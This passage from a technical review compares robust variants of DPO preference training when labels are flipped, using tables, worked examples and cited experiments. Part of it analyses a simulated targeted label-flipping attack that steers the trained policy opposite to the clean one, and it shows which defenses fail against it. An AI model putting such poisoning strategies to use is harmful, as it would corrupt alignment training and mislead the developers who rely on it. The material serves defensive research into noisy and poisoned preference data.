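Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 labels, or 30%. In one condition they chose the labels at random. In another they flipped the pairs with the highest impact, where a flip changes the gradient most. A correctly labeled pair pulls the model toward the better response with strength 1 − p, and after a flip it pulls toward the worse one with strength p. The total change is (1 − p) + p = 1 whatever the model's current value of p, so a pair's impact depends only on how much the features of its two responses differ. In a third, targeted condition, a simulated attacker chose flips whose combined effect steers training toward a particular policy.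 That policy was as far from the reference as the one DPO learns from clean labels, but in the opposite direction.

The researchers measured each method's distance from clean DPO, the policy that DPO learns from the unflipped labels. For each of 5,000 held-out prompts they listed 100 responses, compared the probabilities that the two policies gave them, and averaged the KL divergence. They gave rDPO the true flip rate and set Dr. DPO's β′ to 1. KLDPO ran at τ = 0.05, with no weight above 10, and WDPO at ρ = 0.01. The distances were:

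| Method | No flips | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

With random flips, rDPO comes closest to clean DPO, and the two worst-case methods are the furthest from it. With targeted flips, the worst-case methods are the closest, while rDPO and Dr. DPO are more than three times as far from clean DPO as plain DPO is. The figures for random flips are averages over ten sets of flips, but each of the last two columns comes from a single attack.

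### Why the ranking reverses

A small calculation reproduces the pattern. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A on every comparison, and 30% of all labels are flipped. The flips could be spread evenly, or an attacker could flip 60% of the labels on half of the comparisons and none on the rest. If a model can fit each comparison separately, it gives A these probabilities:

| Flips on the comparison | Recorded labels for A | DPO | rDPO, ε = 0.3 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | KLDPO, τ = 0.05 |
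|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 60% | 42% | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| None | 90% | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |

When the flips are spread evenly, rDPO recovers the true 90% preference. On the comparisons the attacker chose, the recorded labels favor the wrong response, and rDPO strengthens that preference because it is designed to correct for flips that weaken a correct preference. Dr. DPO drives the wrong response's preference probability to 1. Plain DPO also ranks the wrong response first, but only narrowly.

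The parameters in the experiment show the same thing. Under the targeted attack, DPO's parameters ended up 30.7 units from those of clean DPO. The parameters of rDPO and Dr. DPO ended up between 54 and 58 units away, farther than the attacker's target, which was 40.3 units away.

Less extreme flip patterns harm rDPO less. When Luo and colleagues simulated flips that depend on an irrelevant feature, DPO and rDPO missed the true direction by almost the same angle, about 16 degrees at a 10% flip rate and 58 degrees at 40%. Even at 40%, rDPO's relative error was slightly smaller, at 0.84 compared with 0.90. rDPO lengthens the parameter vector that flips have shrunk, which can still bring it closer to the true vector as long as the two are less than 90 degrees apart. The targeted attack was designed to reverse the vector's direction, and lengthening a reversed vector always increases the error.

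That may be why *When Human Preferences Flip* finds rDPO, cDPO and ROPO moderately resilient on language models, and DPO much less so. The flips in that paper also depend on features of the pair, such as length, but nobody chose them to push the model toward a particular goal.

### Why the worst-case methods barely move

KLDPO and WDPO stay between 0.089 and 0.107 in all four conditions. This stability could mean that they resist wrong labels, or that they hardly learn from the labels at all.

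The attacker's target is 40.3 units from clean DPO in parameter distance, and the reference policy lies halfway between them, about 20 units from clean DPO. Yang and colleagues report both parameter distance and KL divergence for several runs. KL divergence typically grows with the square of parameter distance, so scaling those runs to 20 units gives a KL divergence of roughly 0.10 to 0.13. By this rough estimate, KLDPO and WDPO finished about as far from clean DPO as a policy with no preference training beyond the reference.

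Their settings make this plausible. In the idealized case where a model fits every comparison separately, KLDPO shrinks each margin to τ/(1 + τ) of its size, which is 1/21 at τ = 0.05. The limit on the weights reduces this shrinkage somewhat. The connection is more direct for WDPO, because in a log-linear model its penalty on sensitivity to the input becomes a penalty on squared distance from the reference.

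Yang and colleagues also ran plain DPO with a mild penalty of this kind. It scored 0.069 without flips, 0.087 with random flips, 0.109 with highest-impact flips and 0.130 with targeted ones. WDPO's penalty starts out ten times as strong, which could explain why its results vary even less. A DPO run with an equally strong penalty would show whether worst-case weighting adds anything beyond the penalty.

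Staying near the reference is a reasonable defense if the reference is good and an attacker may have reversed a third of the labels. In this experiment, the reference had already been trained on the same pairs with a simpler ranking loss. But staying near it hurts results a lot when the labels are sound. With random flips, plain DPO came more than twice as close to clean DPO as either worst-case method.

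### Trimming by impact

Yang and colleagues propose a defense that removes the K pairs with the highest impact, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. This defense doesn't use the loss. Reversing a label doesn't change a pair's impact, so a developer can choose which pairs to remove before training, without knowing which labels are wrong. A softer version keeps every pair but gives the high-impact ones less weight. With the settings used here, the highest-impact pair keeps 9% of its normal weight.

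Trimming by impact avoids the self-confirming loop, because the model's mistakes don't affect which pairs it trains on. It also doesn't single out labels that contradict the model. But it removes correctly labeled pairs whenever the two responses differ strongly, and the model may learn the most from those pairs.

| Method | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
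| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The method gets an excellent result on highest-impact flips because, by design, it removes exactly the 48,000 pairs that the attack flipped. The remaining distance of 0.018 comes from losing those pairs. Trimming 48,000 pairs from clean data gives the same distance, and soft trimming gives 0.007.

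Trimming did worse than no defense against the targeted attack. It removed 20,232 of the flipped pairs (42%) and 27,768 correctly labeled ones. This lowered the share of flipped labels from 30% to 25%, but it also removed high-impact pairs that counteracted the attack. Adding the penalty to trimming reduced the distance to 0.118. Most of that improvement comes from the penalty, since DPO with the penalty alone reaches 0.130.

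Smaller experiments on SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback gave similar results. Each used 6,000 training pairs and targeted attacks on 5 to 30% of the labels. Trimming alone was never clearly better than DPO and was usually worse. Adding trimming to the penalty changed the distance by at most 0.004. The researchers also used validation data to choose K when 20% of the labels were flipped. In eight of nine runs, the best choice for plain trimming was to remove nothing. A developer couldn't choose K this way in practice, because it requires measuring distance from a policy trained on clean labels.

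For a log-linear policy, Yang and colleagues guarantee a limit on how far any set of up to K flips can move the method's gradient. The limit is the bias from removing clean pairs plus the largest possible effect of the flips that remain. It holds for every attack, including the targeted one, but it doesn't mean the method will do better than DPO.

### Why Dr. DPO did well in earlier tests

Under random flips, Dr. DPO was twice as far from clean DPO as plain DPO was, yet it beat DPO at every flip rate in tests by Wu and colleagues. Different measures could explain much of this discrepancy. Wu and colleagues measured how often a model ranked test pairs correctly and how often GPT-4 preferred its answers. Ranking accuracy doesn't depend on how strong a preference is, whereas distance from clean DPO counts overconfidence as an error even when the model ranks every pair correctly. In the first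 row of the calculation above, for example, DPO and Dr. DPO both rank A first, but neither matches the true value of 0.90.

Distance from clean DPO also doesn't measure response quality, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A policy that people liked better than clean DPO would still get a poor score. Of the 100 responses listed for each prompt, 98 are drawn at random from the response pool and mostly answer other questions. The score therefore depends heavily on how a policy rates irrelevant text, which training on preference pairs doesn't directly target.

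The models also differ in how much they can memorize. A policy with 384 weights can't memorize 48,000 flipped labels, but Pythia-2.8B, which Wu and colleagues used in their main experiment, could memorize some of them. Dr. DPO gives little weight to badly fitted pairs, which is more useful when the model could memorize flipped labels.

Tuning is a less likely explanation for the gap, since both teams used β′ = 1, although Wu and colleagues found that smaller values worked better at high flip rates and Yang and colleagues used only that value. Yang and colleagues' near-zero distance for Dr. DPO on clean labels is harder to explain. At β′ = 1, the method should push contested comparisons toward certainty even without flips, and so end up some way from DPO. The Dr. DPO figures therefore deserve some caution.

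Tests on newer language models fall between the two results. In August 2026, Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, two preference datasets, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. A reward model compared each method's answers with those of DPO trained on the same labels, so 50% means no difference. Average win rates over three benchmarks, in percent, were:

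| Data and method | No added flips | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar-60k, Dr. DPO | 46.2 | 51.8 | 54.3 |
| Nectar-60k, ROPO | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 |
| ORPO-mix-40k, Dr. DPO | 50.8 | 50.6 | 51.9 |
| ORPO-mix-40k, ROPO | 50.3 | 62.0 | 68.7 |

Dr. DPO improves slightly on DPO when many labels are wrong. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark without added flips, it averaged 50.3%, so these tests didn't reproduce the general advantage that Wu and colleagues found. The settings may partly explain this. At β = 0.01, the difference in log-probabilities has to change by 100 to move a margin by 1. After a single training pass, most fits were probably still near 0.5, where Dr. DPO weights all pairs almost equally.

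ROPO, which filters out the worst-fitted pairs and gives the rest less weight, gained much more from flipped labels. It also did far worse when the labels were mostly right. Without added flips, it averaged 59.6% on UltraFeedback but 39.0% on HH-Golden and 34.6% on Nectar-60k, and its worst single result was 12.7%. This is good evidence that giving badly fitted pairs less weight can hurt performance, although ROPO's settings may not have suited those datasets.

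A smaller test on 80 prompts used Qwen2.5-1.5B and compared every method with DPO trained on clean labels. Dr. DPO's win rate fell from 51% to 34% as the share of flipped labels rose from 5% to 30%, while ROPO's stayed between 55% and 65%. These figures are noisy. Across three training runs with different random seeds, clean DPO's win rate on these prompts had a standard deviation of almost 8 points.

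Cho and colleagues also report results for a method they label rDPO, but these may not apply to Chowdhury and colleagues' method, because Cho and colleagues cite a variant that corrects for response length when describing their baselines. None of Cho and colleagues' tests includes KLDPO or WDPO, so the comparison on SHP is the main evidence covering both directions of weighting.

### Flipped labels and changing preferences together

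No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary flipped labels and preference shift separately in one experiment.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, come close. They fine-tuned a model to turn goals such as "prioritize older individuals" into reward functions for a health program that can phone only a limited number of mothers each week. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of the share of people who prefer one response. It then shifts q against the model's current preference by up to

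√(ρ q(1 − q)),

where ρ sets the size of the ambiguity set. They found this more robust to noisy labels than DPO and earlier distributionally robust versions, both on the health task and on UltraFeedback.

However, DPO-PRO treats wrong labels and changed preferences as one kind of uncertainty. In Example B, with ρ = 0.05, it would train toward 73% for A instead of the recorded 82%. The lower target is a sensible precaution if future users will be more divided, but correcting the random flips would require raising the target to 90%.

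The two problems can also partly cancel. Suppose people split 90:10 when the data are collected, and the model later serves either the same population or one that splits 60:40. The table gives the expected loss for a single comparison, with 10% of the labels flipped at random or none, and with rDPO given the correct flip rate:

| Method | Same people, no flips | Same people, 10% flips | New people, no flips | New people, 10% flips |
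|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| rDPO | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

DPO does better on the new population when trained with flipped labels than with clean ones, because the flips move it toward an even split and the new users are more evenly split than the old ones. Correcting the flips with rDPO removes this accidental benefit. If the new users agreed more than the old ones, splitting 95:5 for example, the flips would move DPO away from their preferences and rDPO would do better. Testing flipped labels and preference shifts separately can't reveal these interactions.

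## Methods that try to separate rare preferences from wrong labels

A developer who expects both wrong labels and new users can't handle both by raising or lowering the weight on all badly fitted pairs, because wrong labels need less weight, rare preferences need more, and the loss doesn't distinguish them. Several methods therefore use other information, such as who gave the label, how other annotators voted, what the responses look like, or how the model reacts to a reworded prompt.

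### Groups of annotators

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, take the worst case over groups of people instead of single pairs. Their objective is

min over θ of [ max over groups g of L_g(θ) ],

where L_g is the average loss on the pairs that group g labeled. Training gradually raises the weight of groups with a high average loss. Within a group every pair has the same weight, so each pair's pull is DPO's 1 − p times a factor for its group.

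One flipped label then has little effect on the weights. If a flip raises the loss of one pair in a group of 50 from 0.1 to 2.3, the group's average rises by only 0.04. Under KLDPO with τ = 1, the same flip would raise that pair's weight ninefold relative to the others.

The earlier example had 50 pairs from screen-reader users and 950 from everyone else, with 10% of the labels flipped in each group. The average loss is 1.8 for the screen-reader users and 0.35 for the majority. Group weighting would therefore raise the weight of the 45 correct minority labels, all of which a loss filter would discard. It would also raise the weight of the group's five flipped labels, but the correct ones outnumber them nine to one. Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on public-opinion data from different countries and report better results for the worst-off groups.

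Group weighting works poorly when one group's labels are noisier than the rest. Suppose two equally large groups both prefer response A by 90:10, but one group's annotators work in a hurry and get 30% of their labels backwards. The hurried group's labels then split 66:34. No model can get its loss on those labels below 0.64, while a model that gives A a probability of 0.90 has a loss of 0.33 on the careful group's labels. Plain DPO would settle at 0.78, the average of the two splits. Group weighting settles at 0.66, the hurried group's split, because that group has the higher loss whenever the model favors A. If the hurried annotators also tend to pick the longer answer, the model will favor length for both groups.

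A developer could instead compare each group's loss with the lowest loss that a model trained only on that group can reach. In this example, training would then settle at about 0.79. But that lowest loss is hard to estimate from 50 pairs, and this correction doesn't remove errors that follow a pattern.

Group weighting also requires groups that match the differences in preference. Many datasets don't record who labeled each pair, and DORO's experiments showed that tuning for the worst-off group is hard without that information. If a dataset records country but not screen-reader use, screen-reader users are a minority within every group, and plain DPO's weighting applies to them.

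### Several votes on the same pair

DPO-PRO, the method of Kim and colleagues, needs no groups, but it needs an estimate q of the share of people who prefer response A in each pair. The estimate can come from several annotators, repeated queries to an AI judge, or a reward model's scores. Kim and colleagues argue that the main uncertainty is about the preferences, because developers control which prompts and responses go into the data. Their ambiguity set therefore keeps the pairs and their weights fixed and varies only the label probabilities.

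The adjustment follows in a few lines. Let m be the margin in favor of A. The loss is −log σ(m) if the label names A and −log σ(−m) if it names B, and the first minus the second equals −m. An adversary who replaces q with another share s gets an expected loss of

−s log σ(m) − (1 − s) log σ(−m),

which is a straight line in s with slope −m. The worst s is therefore at one end of the allowed range, which Kim and colleagues define by (s − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q). If the model favors A, the adversary lowers the share to

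s = q − √(ρq(1 − q)),

or to zero if this is negative. If the model favors B, the adversary raises it by the same amount, up to a maximum of 1. Substituting s back into the loss gives DPO's loss on the divided votes plus a penalty of

√(ρq(1 − q)) · |m|,

apart from the limits at zero and one.

The penalty is largest for an even split and vanishes for a unanimous vote. When the model agrees with the majority, it has the same form as cDPO's term εm, with a value of ε that depends on how divided the votes are. If the model could fit each pair separately, DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 would settle as follows:

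| Votes for A | Shift | Model settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.50 |

If annotators split more closely than about 65:35, the model learns no preference between the two responses, because the penalty outweighs the majority's lead. That is a good outcome for the bean recipes. The method also handles the hot-pot pair well if several annotators read the prompt carefully. If four of five vote for the plain paragraph and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the pull toward the paragraph rises from 0.70 to 0.83.

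With only one label per pair, q is 0 or 1, the shift is zero, and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε, but then every pair has the same shift and the method cannot distinguish divided votes from unanimous ones. Collecting more votes from the same source doesn't reveal errors that those votes share. An AI judge that prefers headings on all ten queries produces a unanimous vote that may be wrong.

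Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small 2024 model, on UltraFeedback. A reward model supplied the true preference shares, and the researchers mixed in reversed preferences at rates of 30%, which they call low noise, and 60%, which they call high. The first three columns below show how often the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the chosen response in the data, and the last three show win rates according to GPT-4o-mini, all in percent:

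| Method | Reward model, 0% | 30% | 60% | GPT-4o-mini, 0% | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

According to the paper's text, DPO-PRO beats the baselines at every noise level on the reward-model measures, but at 30% noise both baselines score higher on both measures. Without noise, DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.008 leads according to the reward model but not according to GPT-4o-mini. It leads according to both only at 60% noise, which reverses every majority. A true share of 90% becomes 42%, and all shares end up between 40 and 60%. With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO leaves the model indifferent across that whole range, so it wins at this noise level by learning less from data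 that point the wrong way.

The loss used for the Dr. DPO baseline is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues' appendix gives it as a soft maximum, which is the KL worst case, but Wu and colleagues published it as a soft minimum. If the code follows the appendix, the baseline was closer to KLDPO than to Dr. DPO as published.

On the public-health task, where a Llama 3 model writes reward functions for allocating phone calls, DPO-PRO had a win rate of 63.9% at 30% noise, compared with 45.0% for DPO. Without noise, its win rate was 35.3%, compared with 55.0% for DPO. A robust method may do worse on clean data, but robustness doesn't explain why DPO-PRO's win rate rose by almost 29 points when noise was added. The sample outputs are easier to interpret. When asked to favor young and elderly mothers, the DPO model wrote a reward function that also favored low income, while the DPO-PRO model left income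 out.

TPO, from October 2026, combines a worst case over groups with a worst case over label flips. An adversary choosing which labels to flip always flips them against the model's current preference, so the label-flip part hedges in the same direction as DPO-PRO. It prepares the model for users who disagree with each other more than the labels in the data do.

### Features that predict errors

Annotators may make more mistakes on long responses or on text that is hard to read. FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, is designed to learn such patterns. It estimates a flip probability ε_i for each pair with a logistic regression on the two responses' lengths, how probable they are under the model, and their implicit rewards. For each of these, the regression uses the average over the two responses and the size of the difference. Reversing the label doesn't change these features,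 so they describe the pair without showing whether the model ranks the two responses in the same order as the label.

FA-DPO then trains on the exact likelihood of a noisy label, with ε_i in place of a single flip rate. For a pair at p = 0.1, the pull depends on ε_i like this:

| Estimated ε_i | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.07 |

Above 0.5, the pull is negative and training favors the response labeled as rejected. Two pairs that the model fits equally badly can therefore be treated very differently. For example, if labeling errors occur mainly on long technical answers and the hot-pot responses are short, the hot-pot label keeps most of its pull while a flipped label on a long answer loses it.

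That works only if rare preferences and errors have different features. The method must also distinguish a high flip probability from a real division of opinion, which it can't do from the recorded labels alone. The paper proves that the model reaches the same optimum as on clean data if the flip probabilities are correct, and that the estimated flip probabilities converge to the correct ones if the model's preferences are already correct. Neither result covers training that starts with both wrong, as FA-DPO's does in practice. A warm-up phase helps, since accuracy on HH-Golden with 20% flips was at least 96.8% with it and at most 85.0% without it.

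The experiments used flips that depend on the pair. A randomly initialized logistic model computed a flip probability from the same kinds of features, and the researchers flipped every label for which it exceeded 0.8. With 40% of labels flipped, the results in percent were:

| Model and data | Accuracy: DPO | Best other baseline | FA-DPO | Win rate: DPO | Best other baseline | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
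| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9 | 54.1 | 70.8 | 64.4 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| Pythia-1B, HH-Golden | 58.6 | 62.0 | 98.8 | 26.9 | 54.1 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0 | 66.6 | 78.9 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1 | 64.4 | 78.5 | 35.4 | 45.0 | 59.0 |

These are the largest gains from any method discussed here, and they come from the most favorable test. The flips follow a rule of the form FA-DPO assumes. Because of the threshold, they also fill whole regions of the feature space, so once the method finds a region, it can reverse nearly every label there. The researchers made the task harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length features, but no one has shown that real annotators' errors follow length this closely. The regression might also be unable to distinguish such errors from honest preferences about length, which Zhang and colleagues found to be the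 most common source of disagreement.

### Clean, flipped or tied

PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, again uses the model's own margin but distinguishes three kinds of pair. A clean pair should train as usual, a flipped pair should train in reverse, and a tied pair should not produce a large margin in either direction.

The method first standardizes each margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. With the settings used for the main results, the standardized margin z gives these scores:

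clean: z/0.55
flipped: −z/0.55
tied: −|z|/1.15

Each score also includes a constant for how common the state is at the outset. Cho and colleagues don't list these constants among their settings, so the example below assumes they are equal. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to 1, turns them into three shares. The total loss is

(1 − w) · DPO loss + w · (mixture of the three losses, weighted by the shares).

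The clean loss is the DPO loss, the flipped loss is the DPO loss with the label reversed, and the tied loss is log(1 + e^|m|), which grows with the size of the margin m. The correction weight is w = 0.85 · [(largest share − 1/3)/(2/3)]^0.8, so the correction is strong only when one state's share is much larger than the others'. The weight is zero for the first 7% of training.

Suppose the average margin is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 1.4. The pair with the flipped arithmetic label has p = 0.1 and a margin of −2.2. The pair of bean recipes has p = 0.5 and a margin of 0.

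| | Arithmetic (flipped) | Bean recipes (tied) |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized margin z | −2.0 | −0.43 |
| Clean, flipped and tied shares | 0.1%, 99.5%, 0.5% | 14%, 66%, 21% |
| Correction weight w | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Pull in DPO | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Pull in PLC-DPO | 0.06 | 0.14 |

PLC-DPO puts 84% of the weight on the reversed arithmetic label, but the net gradient still points slightly toward the wrong answer. The model already gives the reversed label a probability of 0.9, so that label contributes only a small gradient, while the remaining 16% of the weight, on DPO's loss for the original label, contributes a larger one in the opposite direction. The correction mostly stops the model from learning the error.

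The method assigns the bean recipes mainly to the flipped state, because subtracting the average margin makes an indifferent model look as if it contradicted the label. With equal constants, the tied share cannot exceed one third, because the tied score is at most zero and one of the other two is always at least zero. At z = 0, all three shares are one third, w is zero, and the pair trains with plain DPO. The method still reduces the pull on the recipes, but mainly because the original and flipped labels pull in opposite directions.

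PLC-DPO doesn't help the screen-reader user. The hot-pot label also has p = 0.1, so PLC-DPO treats it the same way as the arithmetic label, even though the two have different causes.

Cho and colleagues compared six methods with DPO in 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, without adding flips. A reward model judged the answers. The average win rates, in percent, include their "rDPO", which appears to be a variant that corrects for length:

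| Data | Combinations | PLC-DPO | "rDPO" | Dr. DPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7 | 45.4 | 50.2 | 59.6 |
| HH-Golden | 15 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 52.7 | 39.0 |
| Nectar-60k | 14 | 50.6 | 49.2 | 48.5 | 34.6 |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 7 | 50.2 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| All | 57 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 50.3 | 46.7 |

PLC-DPO has the best average, and its worst result, 41.2%, is far better than ROPO's. But on two of the four datasets it is no better than DPO. Its largest gain, 24 points, is on HH-Golden, where a stronger model wrote the chosen responses and few labels can be wrong. Correcting flipped labels can't explain a gain that large. A more likely reason is that PLC-DPO limits how far margins grow.

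When Cho and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, PLC-DPO's average win rate over DPO trained on the same labels rose to 72.3% on Nectar-60k and 69.5% on ORPO-mix-40k. ROPO, which can discard a label but not reverse it, did nearly as well, so being able to reverse labels added little at that flip rate. PLC-DPO's main advantage over ROPO is that it does much less damage when the labels are correct.

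To test whether the tied state responds to human disagreement, Cho and colleagues scored 10,461 MultiPref pairs without training on them. The average tied share was 8.1% when annotators agreed, 9.0% when they split, and 10.0% when most of them called the pair a tie. This is the expected order, and with so many pairs it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the differences are so small that the method treats a pair most annotators call a tie almost the same as one on which they all agree.

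In another test, they replaced 30% of the training pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores. The tied share averaged 9.4% on these pairs and 8.4% on the others, while the flipped share averaged 19.4% and 12.7%. As in the worked example, the method mostly treats ties as possible flips. In a smaller experiment, removing the tied state lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6%.

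### Checks for self-confirmation

PLC-DPO uses the model it is training to diagnose labels, so it could enter the self-confirming loop described earlier. Cho and colleagues ran three checks, the first two on data with 20% flipped labels. First, they extended the initial phase of plain DPO from 7% to 30% of training, which barely changed how well the flipped share identified flips and raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. Second, they measured when the correction took place, and only 1.9% of the total fell in the first fifth of training, when the margins are least reliable. Third, they compared the flipped share with the judgments of an independent reward model on 8,000 held-out pairs, and the reward model tended to disagree with the label where the flipped share was high.

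These checks are reassuring about early accidents. They say less about rare preferences, because the independent reward model may share the majority's tastes.

It is also unclear how well PLC-DPO finds flipped labels. The 73% rate at which it distinguished flipped pairs from clean ones comes from one test with 20% flips. In another test, which Cho and colleagues describe as corrupting hard pairs, the figure was 49% at the same flip rate and only 29% when they flipped 5% of the labels. In that last case, the method tended to rate untouched pairs as more likely to be mislabeled than the flipped ones.

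Luo and colleagues later ran PLC-DPO with its released settings on Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured how much of the correction landed on flipped pairs. With 10, 20 and 30% of labels flipped, the flipped pairs received 10, 20 and 30% of the correction, the same shares they would receive if PLC-DPO picked pairs at random. However, Luo and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they recomputed the corrections from the final model, which may have memorized some flips by then. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on clean labels was still about 54% at all three flip rates, but its success in that experiment probably didn't come from finding the wrong labels.

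### Reliability weights

Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, gives each label a reliability w_i between 0 and 1. The probability of the recorded label becomes

w_i p_i + (1 − w_i)(1 − p_i).

At w_i = 1 this is DPO, at w_i = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and at w_i = 0 the label is reversed. RW-DPO uses the same formula as FA-DPO, with w_i = 1 − ε_i, but learns a separate weight for each pair instead of predicting it from features.

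With that much freedom, the data alone can't determine the weights, because reversing the model's preferences and replacing every w with 1 − w gives exactly the same likelihood. Luo and colleagues resolve this by starting from plain DPO and penalizing any weight below 1. The penalty is capped, so it stays finite even for a full reversal.

In each round, RW-DPO divides the margins by a robust estimate of their spread, without subtracting the average. A label keeps a weight of 1 unless its scaled margin is below zero by more than a chosen cutoff, which was 0.85 standard deviations for the language model. With a spread of 1.4, the arithmetic label at a margin of −2.2 gets a weight of about 0.70, which lowers its pull from 0.90 to 0.11. The bean recipes keep a weight of 1, as does any label with a positive margin, even a wrong one. The hot-pot label is again treated the same as the arithmetic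 label.

Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO can recover the flips even when their share stays fixed as the dataset grows. Both the share of flips it misses and the share of clean labels it wrongly flags shrink toward zero. The main conditions are:

1. The margin is a weighted sum of a fixed number of features.
2. Every label is either fully reliable or fully reversed.
3. The typical margin grows faster than the logarithm of the number of pairs, and few pairs are close calls.
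4. The initial DPO fit approaches the right direction.
5. The cut shrinks toward zero.

The third condition nearly rules out rare opinions. When margins keep growing, the share of people who honestly choose the less popular response goes to zero on almost every comparison, so a label that contradicts the true margin is almost certainly a flip. The condition still allows a preference that depends on the prompt, such as the screen-reader user's, but only if the features can express it and the first fit has already learned it.

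The fourth condition can fail when errors follow a pattern. Luo and colleagues describe a case where flipped labels concentrated in one region of the feature space pull the initial fit toward a wrong direction, and RW-DPO then stays near that direction. The theorem also covers only a fixed number of rounds. Its bound on the error in direction more than triples with each round, so the theorem doesn't show that repeating the procedure improves the model.

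The theorem doesn't cover the language-model experiments. At their settings, a weight can't go below 0.54, so RW-DPO never reversed a label. Its win rates against DPO trained on clean labels were 53.4, 53.7 and 55.1% with 10, 20 and 30% of labels flipped. Between 26 and 51% of its total correction fell on flipped pairs, about twice what chance would produce. PLC-DPO had equally good win rates, although its correction was no better targeted than chance. Both methods also beat DPO by about 3 to 4 points with no added flips. Both ranked clean held-out pairs less accurately than DPO, with about 61% accuracy compared with 65% at 30% flips. Better win rates in this experiment are therefore weak evidence that a method is better at identifying wrong labels.

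Even in simulations that match the theory fairly closely, separate weights add little to a well-chosen global flip rate. When labels were flipped at random, the average relative error was 0.632 for DPO, 0.385 for the exact likelihood with one flip rate, and 0.381 for RW-DPO. When label errors were tied to a skewed, irrelevant feature, it was 0.530 for the exact likelihood and 0.526 for RW-DPO. The settings for all the methods could be tuned on clean validation labels, which a developer may not have.

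Winsorized DPO (wDPO), from March 2026, also treats strong contradictions differently from ambiguous pairs. It takes its name from winsorizing, the statistical practice of capping extreme values. If the model's own fit determines what counts as a strong contradiction, wDPO has the same difficulty with the hot-pot label as PLC-DPO and RW-DPO.

### A second objective

A developer can learn a weighting rule, rather than choose one in advance, by checking how well the resulting model does on a second objective. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) uses this approach, known as bilevel optimization. The inner level trains the language model on weighted pairs, and the outer level adjusts the weights to improve the trained model's score on the second objective.

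Their theory explains what ideal weights would do. If a share q of the recorded labels favors A, and labels for A and B have weights g_A and g_B, the best margin in favor of A is

log[q/(1 − q)] + log(g_A/g_B).

In Example B, the recorded odds are 82 to 18, or 4.6 to 1, and the true odds are 9 to 1, so labels for A must count 1.98 times as much as labels for B to recover the true 90%. This weighting doesn't identify any flips, because it treats genuine and flipped labels for B the same. Qu and colleagues prove that bilevel optimization finds the right ratio if the outer level has the true preference shares for the same kinds of pairs.

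Clean labels would supply that signal, but they are often expensive, so the practical method, PACMR-DPO, does without them. It samples pairs from the noisy training data, ignores their labels, and translates each prompt from English into Chinese and back, leaving the two responses unchanged. The outer objective rewards the model for preferring the same response under both versions of the prompt. The model's own preferences, filtered by confidence, serve as provisional labels.

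A small neural network computes the weights from the difference and the sum of the two implicit rewards. Back-translation could help the network limit memorization. A model that has memorized a flipped label for one prompt may change its preference when the prompt is reworded, and the outer objective would then favor weights that prevent this. Qu and colleagues report gains over several versions of DPO on TL;DR and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, mainly at medium and high rates of random flips.

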